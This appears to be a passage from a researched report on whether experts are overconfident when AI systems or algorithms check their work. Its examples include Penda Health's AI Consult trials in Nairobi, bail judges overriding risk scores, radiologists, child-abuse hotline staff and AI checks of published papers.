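Rechecking finished reports identifies patients whose diagnoses need correcting, and it can cover every case a laboratory handles. At Maccabi, it added only about 1% to the pathologists' working time. But as in Berlin, the count leaves out any cases that both the experts and the program missed.

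A tandem trial measures the miss rate directly because every patient has a second examination, even if the first found nothing. This avoids the verification bias that affected the Berlin study. However, a hospital can't practically give every patient two colonoscopies, so the result describes a few hundred volunteers, examined by endoscopists who knew that someone was about to check their work.

Neither trial's published summary mentions how sure the endoscopists were that they had found everything. Researchers running a tandem trial could easily measure endoscopists' calibration by asking them, after the first examination, how likely it is that they missed nothing.

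## Do clinicians change course when the AI's warning is right?

Few of the studies described so far recorded how confident the experts were. Some clinics do record what an expert did after an AI disagreed with her, which is indirect evidence of how much she trusts her own judgment over the AI's. To interpret this, we need to know how often she should defer to the AI.

### How often an expert should give way

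Suppose that every case has one of two possible answers, which are equally common. An expert is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the average result would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 72 | 8 |
| Expert wrong | 18 | 2 |

The expert and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them, or 69%. Switching to the AI's answer in all 26 would raise the expert's accuracy from 80% to 90%. An expert who usually keeps her first answer when they disagree is acting as if she were more accurate than the AI.

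She can be right more than 90% of the time if she knows which of her answers are doubtful. If she is well calibrated, she should keep an answer when she is more than 90% sure of it. Suppose she is 95% sure of half her answers and 65% sure of the rest. If she kept the first half and deferred to the AI on the second, she would be right 92.5% of the time. She would still defer in nearly three quarters of the disagreements, because most of them would involve her doubtful answers. However her confidence is distributed across her answers, a well-calibrated expert with 80% accuracy could not justify keeping her answer in more than about 52% of disagreements.

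An expert has more reason to defer to the AI if the two tend to make the same errors. If both are wrong in six cases out of 100 instead of two, they disagree in only 18 cases, and the AI is right in 14 of those, or 78%.

All this assumes that the AI is more accurate than the expert. The Berlin radiologists were usually right when they and their AI disagreed, so overriding it would usually have been the right choice. It also assumes that the expert knows how accurate the AI is. If she wrongly believes that it is right only 70% of the time, she may override it often without overrating herself.

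### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice instead of a medical degree. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they write them. A green tick means AI Consult found no problems. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which clinicians can view or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their plan.

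*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not. Penda had assigned its clinicians to the two groups at random. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which funded the study. It covered 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849, apparently because of two swapped digits in the size of the AI group). For the comparison group, the AI ran in shadow mode, so the researchers knew when a red alert would have appeared.

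Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's final rating of at least one part of the notes was still red.

| | With AI Consult | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| First verdict red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, first month | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts resolved hardly more of them than clinicians who weren't shown them. This worried Penda's managers, who had reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good.

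From March, Penda coached clinicians and praised those who used the program well. It also told each clinician with AI Consult her left-in-red rate and how she ranked among her colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking. This hints at overplacement, but nobody had asked the clinicians to guess their rank beforehand. The ranking also measured how they responded to the AI, so an excellent clinician who rightly ignored bad alerts could have ranked near the bottom.

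The left-in-red rate then fell to 20%, but 35% of visits still started in red, so clinicians probably left more than half of those unresolved. The share of visits starting in red had fallen from 45%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that the AI would not flag.

A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the AI and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. In the first month, when clinicians mostly ignored the alerts, the reductions were only 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance.

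These physicians read notes and never met the patients, so some of the improvement may be better documentation, as in the Nigerian study. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, and a fuller note would remove these errors most easily. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. About a week later, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a small difference that could be due to chance.

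The ratings also show that an ignored red alert was often not a mistake:

| AI's final verdict | Diagnosis wrong | Choice of tests wrong | Treatment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 29% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 33% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 31% | 34% |

The physicians were more than twice as likely to find an error when the verdict on the diagnosis was red as when it was green, but they still found no error in 54% of the red cases. Red verdicts on tests gave the clinician no useful information. These figures include the shadow-mode group and leave out alerts that clinicians had already resolved, so they may understate how good the alerts were when they first appeared. Even so, Penda could not have assumed that the clinician was wrong to trust her own judgment in every visit left in red.

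### One thousand red alerts

In a later trial at the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked more closely at what clinicians did after an alert (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

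Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the result is compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

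A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 (92%) safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) not clinically justified.

It would be easy to conclude that clinicians wrongly dismissed the AI seven times out of ten. The counts in the paper's flow diagram show something different:

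| Clinician's response | Justified | Unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

In about two thirds of the "unjustified" responses, clinicians had done part of what the AI advised. In another 15 responses, they had followed its advice completely. Only 214 were outright refusals, or 21% of all alerts.

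Partial compliance is hard to interpret because one alert can contain several recommendations. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The AI advised the clinician to reconsider the diagnosis, include the anaemia in the treatment plan, look for its cause and consider testing iron levels. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. If she had stopped there, she would have accepted the AI's main point, but a strict reviewer could still have called her response partial and unjustified.

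Clinicians thus did at least some of what the AI advised after 77% of red alerts, so they did not usually keep their first answer. When they refused outright, the panel judged them wrong 92% of the time (214 of 232). This looks worse than the 69% in the two-answer example, but the panel had to see the AI's advice to judge the response and may have deferred to it.

The panel's verdicts are also somewhat inconsistent. Clinicians ignored 26 pieces of advice the panel had rated as neutral or unsafe, yet the panel found only 18 refusals justified. In at least eight cases, then, it faulted a clinician for ignoring advice it had not endorsed.

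More worryingly, clinicians were poor at separating good advice from bad. They ignored 22% of the advice that the panel approved of and 32% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They fully followed 20% of the good advice and 18% of the rest. Experts who know when to doubt themselves should do better, because they would tend to reject advice when they had good reason to be sure of their own judgment. However, only 82 alerts fell outside the approved group, so the comparison is imprecise.

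### Other reasons for ignoring an alert

A clinician who does not follow good advice may be overconfident, or she may never have read it. In the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult slowed down as more clinicians used it, and red alerts did not appear reliably. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died that month. The AI had issued several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the system did not yet track whether clinicians acknowledged alerts. The case would have looked like an override in an audit log that showed only the alerts and the unchanged treatment.

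Other alerts came too late to be useful. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the consultation, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medication. Penda had also found in testing that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had just explained to a patient. It began checking the notes earlier and coaching clinicians to write them during the visit. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Because Penda fixed the software and began coaching at around the same time, the fall in the left-in-red rate can't show how much of the early inaction each problem caused.

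Slow software is a weaker explanation for differences between clinicians, because they all used the same system. By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, while the least responsive were getting worse again. Korom and colleagues suspect that the least responsive clinicians had generally disengaged, which is different from being too sure of their diagnoses.

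Alert fatigue, in which people see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them, may have contributed to this. AI Consult returned seven or eight verdicts per visit on average, counting the green ones. Early on, it flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, acknowledging one red pop-up could trigger another. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds about half of the AI's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

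A correct alert may not be worth the interruption. The panel's 92% approval rate doesn't rule out alert fatigue, because the panel judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, not whether it would have made much difference to the patient. But a clinician who skims her alerts will miss some important ones. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended a heart exam, and she heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. She said that without the alert, she would have sent him home.

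Clinicians also have local knowledge that the AI lacks. Staff interviewed for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) said that an earlier version of AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya, and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI Consult had treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

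This kind of local knowledge probably explains few of the refusals in the trial, because the panel consisted of Kenyan physicians who would have recognised such mistakes. They would have had more trouble with information the clinician never wrote down, such as how ill a child looked or whether the family could pay for a test. Some of the 214 "unjustified" refusals may therefore have been sensible.

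Some clinicians may also avoid AI advice because they don't want to look dependent on it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to rate a fictional physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the physician scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 if she used AI to verify her decision, and 3.79 if she relied on it as her main tool. At Penda, though, patients couldn't see the alerts, and during the 2025 study managers rewarded clinicians for acting on them, so a clinician who cared about her reputation had a reason to follow the AI.

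### Evidence of overconfidence at Penda

The earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Obong’o and colleagues found that some clinicians used it only for difficult cases and skipped it when they felt confident. The researchers warn of "overconfidence-related underutilisation" and recommend programs that give advice automatically.

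The interviews show that clinicians were confident, but not that they were overconfident. A well-calibrated clinician would also ask for less help with easy cases, especially when the internet connection was slow. Finding overconfidence would have required checking how often clinicians were wrong when they felt no need for advice.

In their review of the same version, Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that unjustified confidence limits the benefit of AI in primary care. They cite a Google experiment with simulated patients, in which primary care physicians were more confident than nurse practitioners and physician associates who had AI support, but performed no better and sometimes worse. The experiment comes closer to measuring overconfidence because it compares confidence with performance. But it involved different clinicians in a different setting, and the review of Penda's records included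 no confidence ratings.

To separate overconfidence from the other explanations, Penda could ask clinicians how sure they are of a diagnosis before the AI comments on it. If those who refused good advice had been 95% sure but were right only 60% of the time, overconfidence would be a likely cause. If they had been only 60% sure, Penda should look instead at workload, alert design or trust in the AI. For comparison, it would also need ratings from visits without an alert.

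### Radiologists who underweight the AI

An experiment can rule out some of the practical explanations, because the researchers control what the expert sees and when. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

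Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In the two-answer example, an expert who is 80% sure of her answer and learns that the AI disagrees should become only 31% sure (8 of 26). If she treats the AI as right 70% of the time instead of 90%, she will still be 63% sure and keep her answer. She may do this because she overrates herself or because she underrates the AI, and we can't tell which from her decision alone.

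The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. An AI and a radiologist who look at the same X-ray may be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-answer example, if their errors are independent, the expert and the AI are right in 97% of the cases where they agree (72 of 74). If both are wrong in six cases out of 100, this falls to 93% (76 of 82). A radiologist who assumes independence would then be 97% sure when she should be 93% sure.

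That form of overconfidence would not appear in a record of disagreements, because it arises when the expert and the AI agree. It could also affect the residents who kept their reading of a mammogram and became more confident after seeing an AI's output.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance. Dividing cases this way would also prevent radiologists from overriding the AI, even when they have important information that it lacks.

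### Automation bias

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) describes a small experiment in which physicians received 20 patient histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists omitted the correct diagnosis. Ten physicians had to say whether they thought each list included it.

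When the correct diagnosis was on the list, the physicians recognised this in 87 of 100 judgments. When it was missing, they still thought it was there in 64 of 100. They had only three minutes per case and could not examine the patient, so some may have trusted the list because they had no better idea. Asking them to question the list did not make their own diagnoses more accurate. They were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians who saw the same lists without being asked to question them, a difference that could be due to chance.

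Penda's clinicians seem to have both passed over helpful advice and followed harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians asked the earlier version of AI Consult for advice. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful advice but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan. In another 115, the AI's advice was potentially harmful, and the clinician's final notes at least partly reflected it in 67 (58%). Clinicians used only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes. The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

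A habit of sticking with the first plan may be a simpler explanation for part of this difference. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "adopt" this advice by doing nothing, but had to change her plan to adopt beneficial advice. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all the visits, so this habit could have produced both the high uptake of bad advice and the low uptake of good advice.

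Some clinicians accepted new and harmful suggestions, including one who prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic on the AI's recommendation. Fewer overrides are therefore not always an improvement. In the two-answer example, an expert who always defers to the AI corrects 18 of her errors per 100 cases but also abandons eight correct answers. Penda's left-in-red rate is a flawed target for the same reason, since a clinician can lower it by dropping a correct diagnosis that the AI flagged.

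## What has been found about judges, emergency doctors and scientists?

In Penda's trials, physicians had to decide whether a clinician had been right to ignore an alert. Some decisions can be checked against later events instead. For example, a judge who releases a defendant before trial is predicting that he will come back to court.

Researchers can use such outcomes to look for mistakes in many thousands of past decisions. They train a model on old cases to predict the outcome from the information on file, then check whether the experts' decisions followed the predicted risk. If a judge jailed many low-risk defendants and released many high-risk ones, according to the model, she may have misjudged them. The experts don't need to see the model's predictions, so researchers can study decisions that the model didn't influence.

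### Two reasons a mismatch may not be a mistake

Selective labels, the lack of outcomes for defendants who were jailed, can make a good decision look like a mistake. Suppose a man with a low predicted risk threatens during his hearing to flee, so the judge jails him. If the file doesn't mention the threat, she appears in the model's data to have jailed a safe defendant for no reason. Because he was in jail, no outcome can show whether he would have fled.

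Experts may also have aims that the model ignores. A judge might accept a higher risk of a missed court date from a defendant who has children to look after, or a lower risk from one charged with a violent crime. If the model predicts only missed court dates, these decisions may look like errors.

Researchers can reduce the problem of selective labels by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten the model ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. The remaining 80 were all released, so the researchers know which of them missed court and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing the ten additional defendants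 to jail.

### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in this way. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

In the simulations, following the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. If judges accepted more crime overall to prevent violent crime or avoid racial inequity, they would therefore also have done better by following it. These results don't rule out other aims, such as keeping parents with their children.

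These results compare the algorithm with the judges as a group. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that can be applied to one judge at a time. It checks whether any information the judge might have known, but which is not on file, could justify her decisions.

For example, take young defendants of the same race whom a model places in the safest tenth. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100, and five of those miss court. Even if all five jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total would be only ten in 100. Now suppose a stricter judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and three miss court. At most seven of the 40 she jailed would have missed court, or 17.5%.

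Now suppose she also releases some young defendants of the same race from the riskiest tenth, and 35% of them miss court. She has jailed people with an average risk of at most 17.5% and released people with an average risk of 35%. Whatever she learned in the courtroom, she can't have predicted both groups accurately and held them to the same standard.

The test therefore depends on which defendants she is supposed to hold to the same standard. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried four assumptions on the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013:

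| A judge's standard may vary with | Judges who failed the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

When researchers test 25 judges, some could fail by chance, so the researchers correct for this. By the most cautious estimate, five of the 25 made systematic mistakes.

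Some of the five may still have had aims that the test left out. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. If judges are reluctant to jail single parents, and single parents are more likely to miss court, a judge could fail the test despite predicting perfectly.

The share of judges who fail also depends on which outcomes are counted. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed. But a judge who cares only about getting defendants to court isn't trying to predict arrests, so the higher figure may partly reflect different aims.

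The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating safe and risky defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants. When the test covered only the defendants in between, every judge passed.

This is evidence of systematic error, but it doesn't show whether the judges were overconfident. A judge may underreact to a defendant's record because she doubts that it predicts much, or because she is overconfident in her own impression of him.

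It also doesn't follow that an algorithm should make all of these judges' decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig measured how well a statistical rule would do in the worst case compatible with the data. The result depended on how harmful one considers jailing someone who would have come back to court. Over a wide range of middling values, the rule did no better than the judges who had failed the test, and for some values it did worse. Rambachan reports a clearer benefit when an algorithm decides only the kinds of cases where judges make systematic mistakes.

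### Judges who override a risk score

The New York studies compared judges with an algorithm the judges had not used. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw a risk score and could override it. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. Each judge received a report with the defendant's scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

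A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed it. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 85% would be people whom she had jailed, so their outcomes are missing. Without assumptions about those outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues could narrow this range because cases were assigned to judges almost at random. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. About 14.7% of that judge's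 defendants would commit misconduct. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

The comparison with random choice is the most striking of these results and also the least certain. The 69% has a standard error of about 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, which is more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points. At the top of that range, the figure for jailed defendants would be about 20%,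 so they may have been riskier than the released defendants.

The estimate that 10% of judges improved on the algorithm is also uncertain. Given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than a fifth. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who performed well in the first half of their cases tended to perform well in the second half. The differences between judges are therefore not just luck, but this doesn't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

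To learn what distinguished the better judges, the researchers divided all the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. A judge counted as low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group could therefore include a judge with an 80% chance of having done worse.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. For example, the low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the report.

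Low-skill judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. Just after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. This made their decisions inconsistent, because two similar defendants could get different decisions depending on whose case came before theirs.

Different aims are a weaker explanation for the judges' poor results than in many other settings, because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In case the judges cared more about serious crimes, Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the other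 judges' poor results.

However, the researchers counted defendants as detained if they could not pay their bail. A judge may have expected a defendant to pay and go home. In that case, his detention reflects his savings, or what the judge knew about them, more than how dangerous she thought he was.

Judges may also worry about blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that went wrong if the algorithm had recommended it. A judge who still fears a scandal may override a recommendation to release someone even if she thinks the recommendation is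 probably right.

This is the court study that comes closest to showing overconfidence. The judges knew the algorithm's assessment, replaced it with their own and usually did worse. If they were trying to follow the law, many of them must have overrated their own judgment or underrated the algorithm's. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking judges how often they expect their overrides to be right and how accurate they think the algorithm is.

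### Emergency doctors and heart attacks

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer applied the method to emergency medicine in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in court, because an untested patient who is having a heart attack may return with complications or die, and the patient's records will often show it.

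Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit. Doctors also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious complications or died. Untested patients might have differed from tested ones in ways missing from the model's data, so the researchers also compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer, and this confirmed the result.

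Doctors test some patients who don't need it and fail to test others who do, which helps to answer the objection about aims. A doctor who fears lawsuits, or whose hospital earns money from tests, might test too many people, and one who wants to save money might test too few. None of these motives easily explains why doctors would do both at once and choose the wrong patients.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. These are systematic errors, but not necessarily overconfidence. A doctor who sent a high-risk patient home would be overconfident if they had been sure the patient's heart was fine, but not if they had never thought about it.

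Studies of whether doctors follow guidelines also raise the question of private knowledge. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because they knew more about the medications.

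### Child-abuse calls with the wrong score

Researchers would ideally test whether experts can recognise an algorithm's mistakes by showing them some false scores. This would be unethical if the experts were deciding whether to protect a child, but it happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and staff could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

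A software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared the staff's decisions with both the original and the corrected scores. Staff overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, for 34% of all the calls that carried it and 43% of the calls that carried it by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good decisions, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

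The staff paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, though the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool would have displayed without the fault, not one that later events proved wrong. Selective labels also remain a problem, because no social worker visited the families whose calls staff had dismissed. Staff did not have to rely on intuition to notice the errors, since they could hear the call and look up the correct records. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well.

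Even so, the staff's overrides contained useful information. An auditor who treated every override of a mandatory label as a sign of overconfidence would have rated the staff worst on the calls where the tool was most often wrong.

### When human judgment adds information

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) provide a test for this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They begin with two patients whose chest X-rays are identical. If a doctor can tell which of them has a collapsed lung, she must be using information not in the X-rays, perhaps from examining the patients.

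Real X-rays are never identical, so Alur and colleagues sort patients into groups within which no algorithm of a given type can predict much about who is ill. They then check whether the doctor's opinion still helps predict who is ill within each group.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 patients in one of these groups have a collapsed lung. An algorithm that can't tell them apart can do no better than give each a 50% chance. Its average squared error, calculated in the same way as the Brier score, is 0.25. A doctor says that 50 patients have a collapsed lung and is right about 40 of them. She says that the other 50 don't, and is right about 40 of those too. If the algorithm now gives an 80% chance to the patients she considers ill and a 20% chance to the others, its error falls to 0.16:

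0.8 × (0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.8)² = 0.16

Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The more closely the doctor's opinion tracks the truth within a group, the more it must improve on any algorithm of that type. If her opinion adds no information, the method gives it no weight.

In the X-ray experiment, the doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but they did better on nearly 30% of the patients, a group the researchers could identify in advance. A doctor who is less accurate than the algorithm on average may therefore still be right to override it for some patients. She would be overconfident if she trusted herself just as much with the others.

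This test measures whether the doctor has extra information, not how sure she is. She could pass it while being far too certain of every diagnosis, because the algorithm needs only her judgment of which patients are more likely to be ill.

### Errors in published research

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other experts in the field review it. But *FLAWS* (2025), which tests how well language models find errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended the papers for publication. Language models now make it practical to check thousands of papers again.

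*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes such a check of papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a leading journal, TMLR. One language model looked for objective mistakes, such as a miscalculation or a proof that doesn't work. Another checked each flag, removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might affect a paper's results. The check excluded matters of taste, such as whether a paper was original.

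The models flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor. If 83% of the other flags were also correct, the 2025 papers averaged about five real mistakes each, plus any that the models missed. Longer papers with more formulas offer more opportunities for mistakes, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become more careless.

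*To Err Is Human* estimates how common errors are, but not what share of them the models catch. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) measures that share on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. The papers contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. Google's tool found 26 of them (89.7%), and a single attempt by a language model found more than half.

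With so few errors, the tool's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. It may be lower for errors that nobody has noticed yet, as those could be harder to find. According to the paper, nearly all of the authors would have caught their mistakes if they had used the tool, but that assumes they would have believed it. At Penda, clinicians ignored more than a fifth of the advice that a panel considered good, and an author who has spent a year on a proof may be just as reluctant to accept that it is wrong.

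The corrections and retractions show that someone eventually acknowledged these 29 errors, but not how the authors would have responded if an AI had flagged them. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* accepted that their solutions were wrong after rechecking them, but they had not yet published those solutions and had little to lose by admitting it.

An error in a published proof does not by itself show that its author was overconfident, because papers rarely state how confident the author was in the proof.

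Some of the missing information already exists for reviewers. ICLR publishes its reviews, including each reviewer's rating of their confidence in the assessment. Researchers could compare these ratings with the errors that AI has since found, and check whether the most confident reviewers were less likely to approve a paper with a broken proof. But the ratings cover the whole review, so a reviewer might be confident that a paper is important without having checked the proof. Asking reviewers separately how confident they are that the main result is correct would measure calibration much better.

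## Do experts err less once a machine checks them?

The New York judges made their decisions years before anyone compared them with an algorithm's. An expert who knows that a machine will check her may take more care, or less if she expects it to catch her mistakes. In Kenya, clinicians' notes triggered fewer red alerts from the AI over time, but the clinicians may have been giving better care or just writing notes in a way that avoided alerts.

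Sport offers a cleaner test, because cameras can measure a ball's position to within a few millimetres. Officials also have no private information that could justify a different call, whereas judges and doctors might.

### Line calls in tennis

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge officials' calls on whether a ball had landed in or out. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed and shows the result on a screen in the stadium. If the official was wrong, the call changes in front of the crowd. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the official was right.

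Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could apply the same standard to both groups. They inferred most of the officials' calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the official must have called it in. Records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

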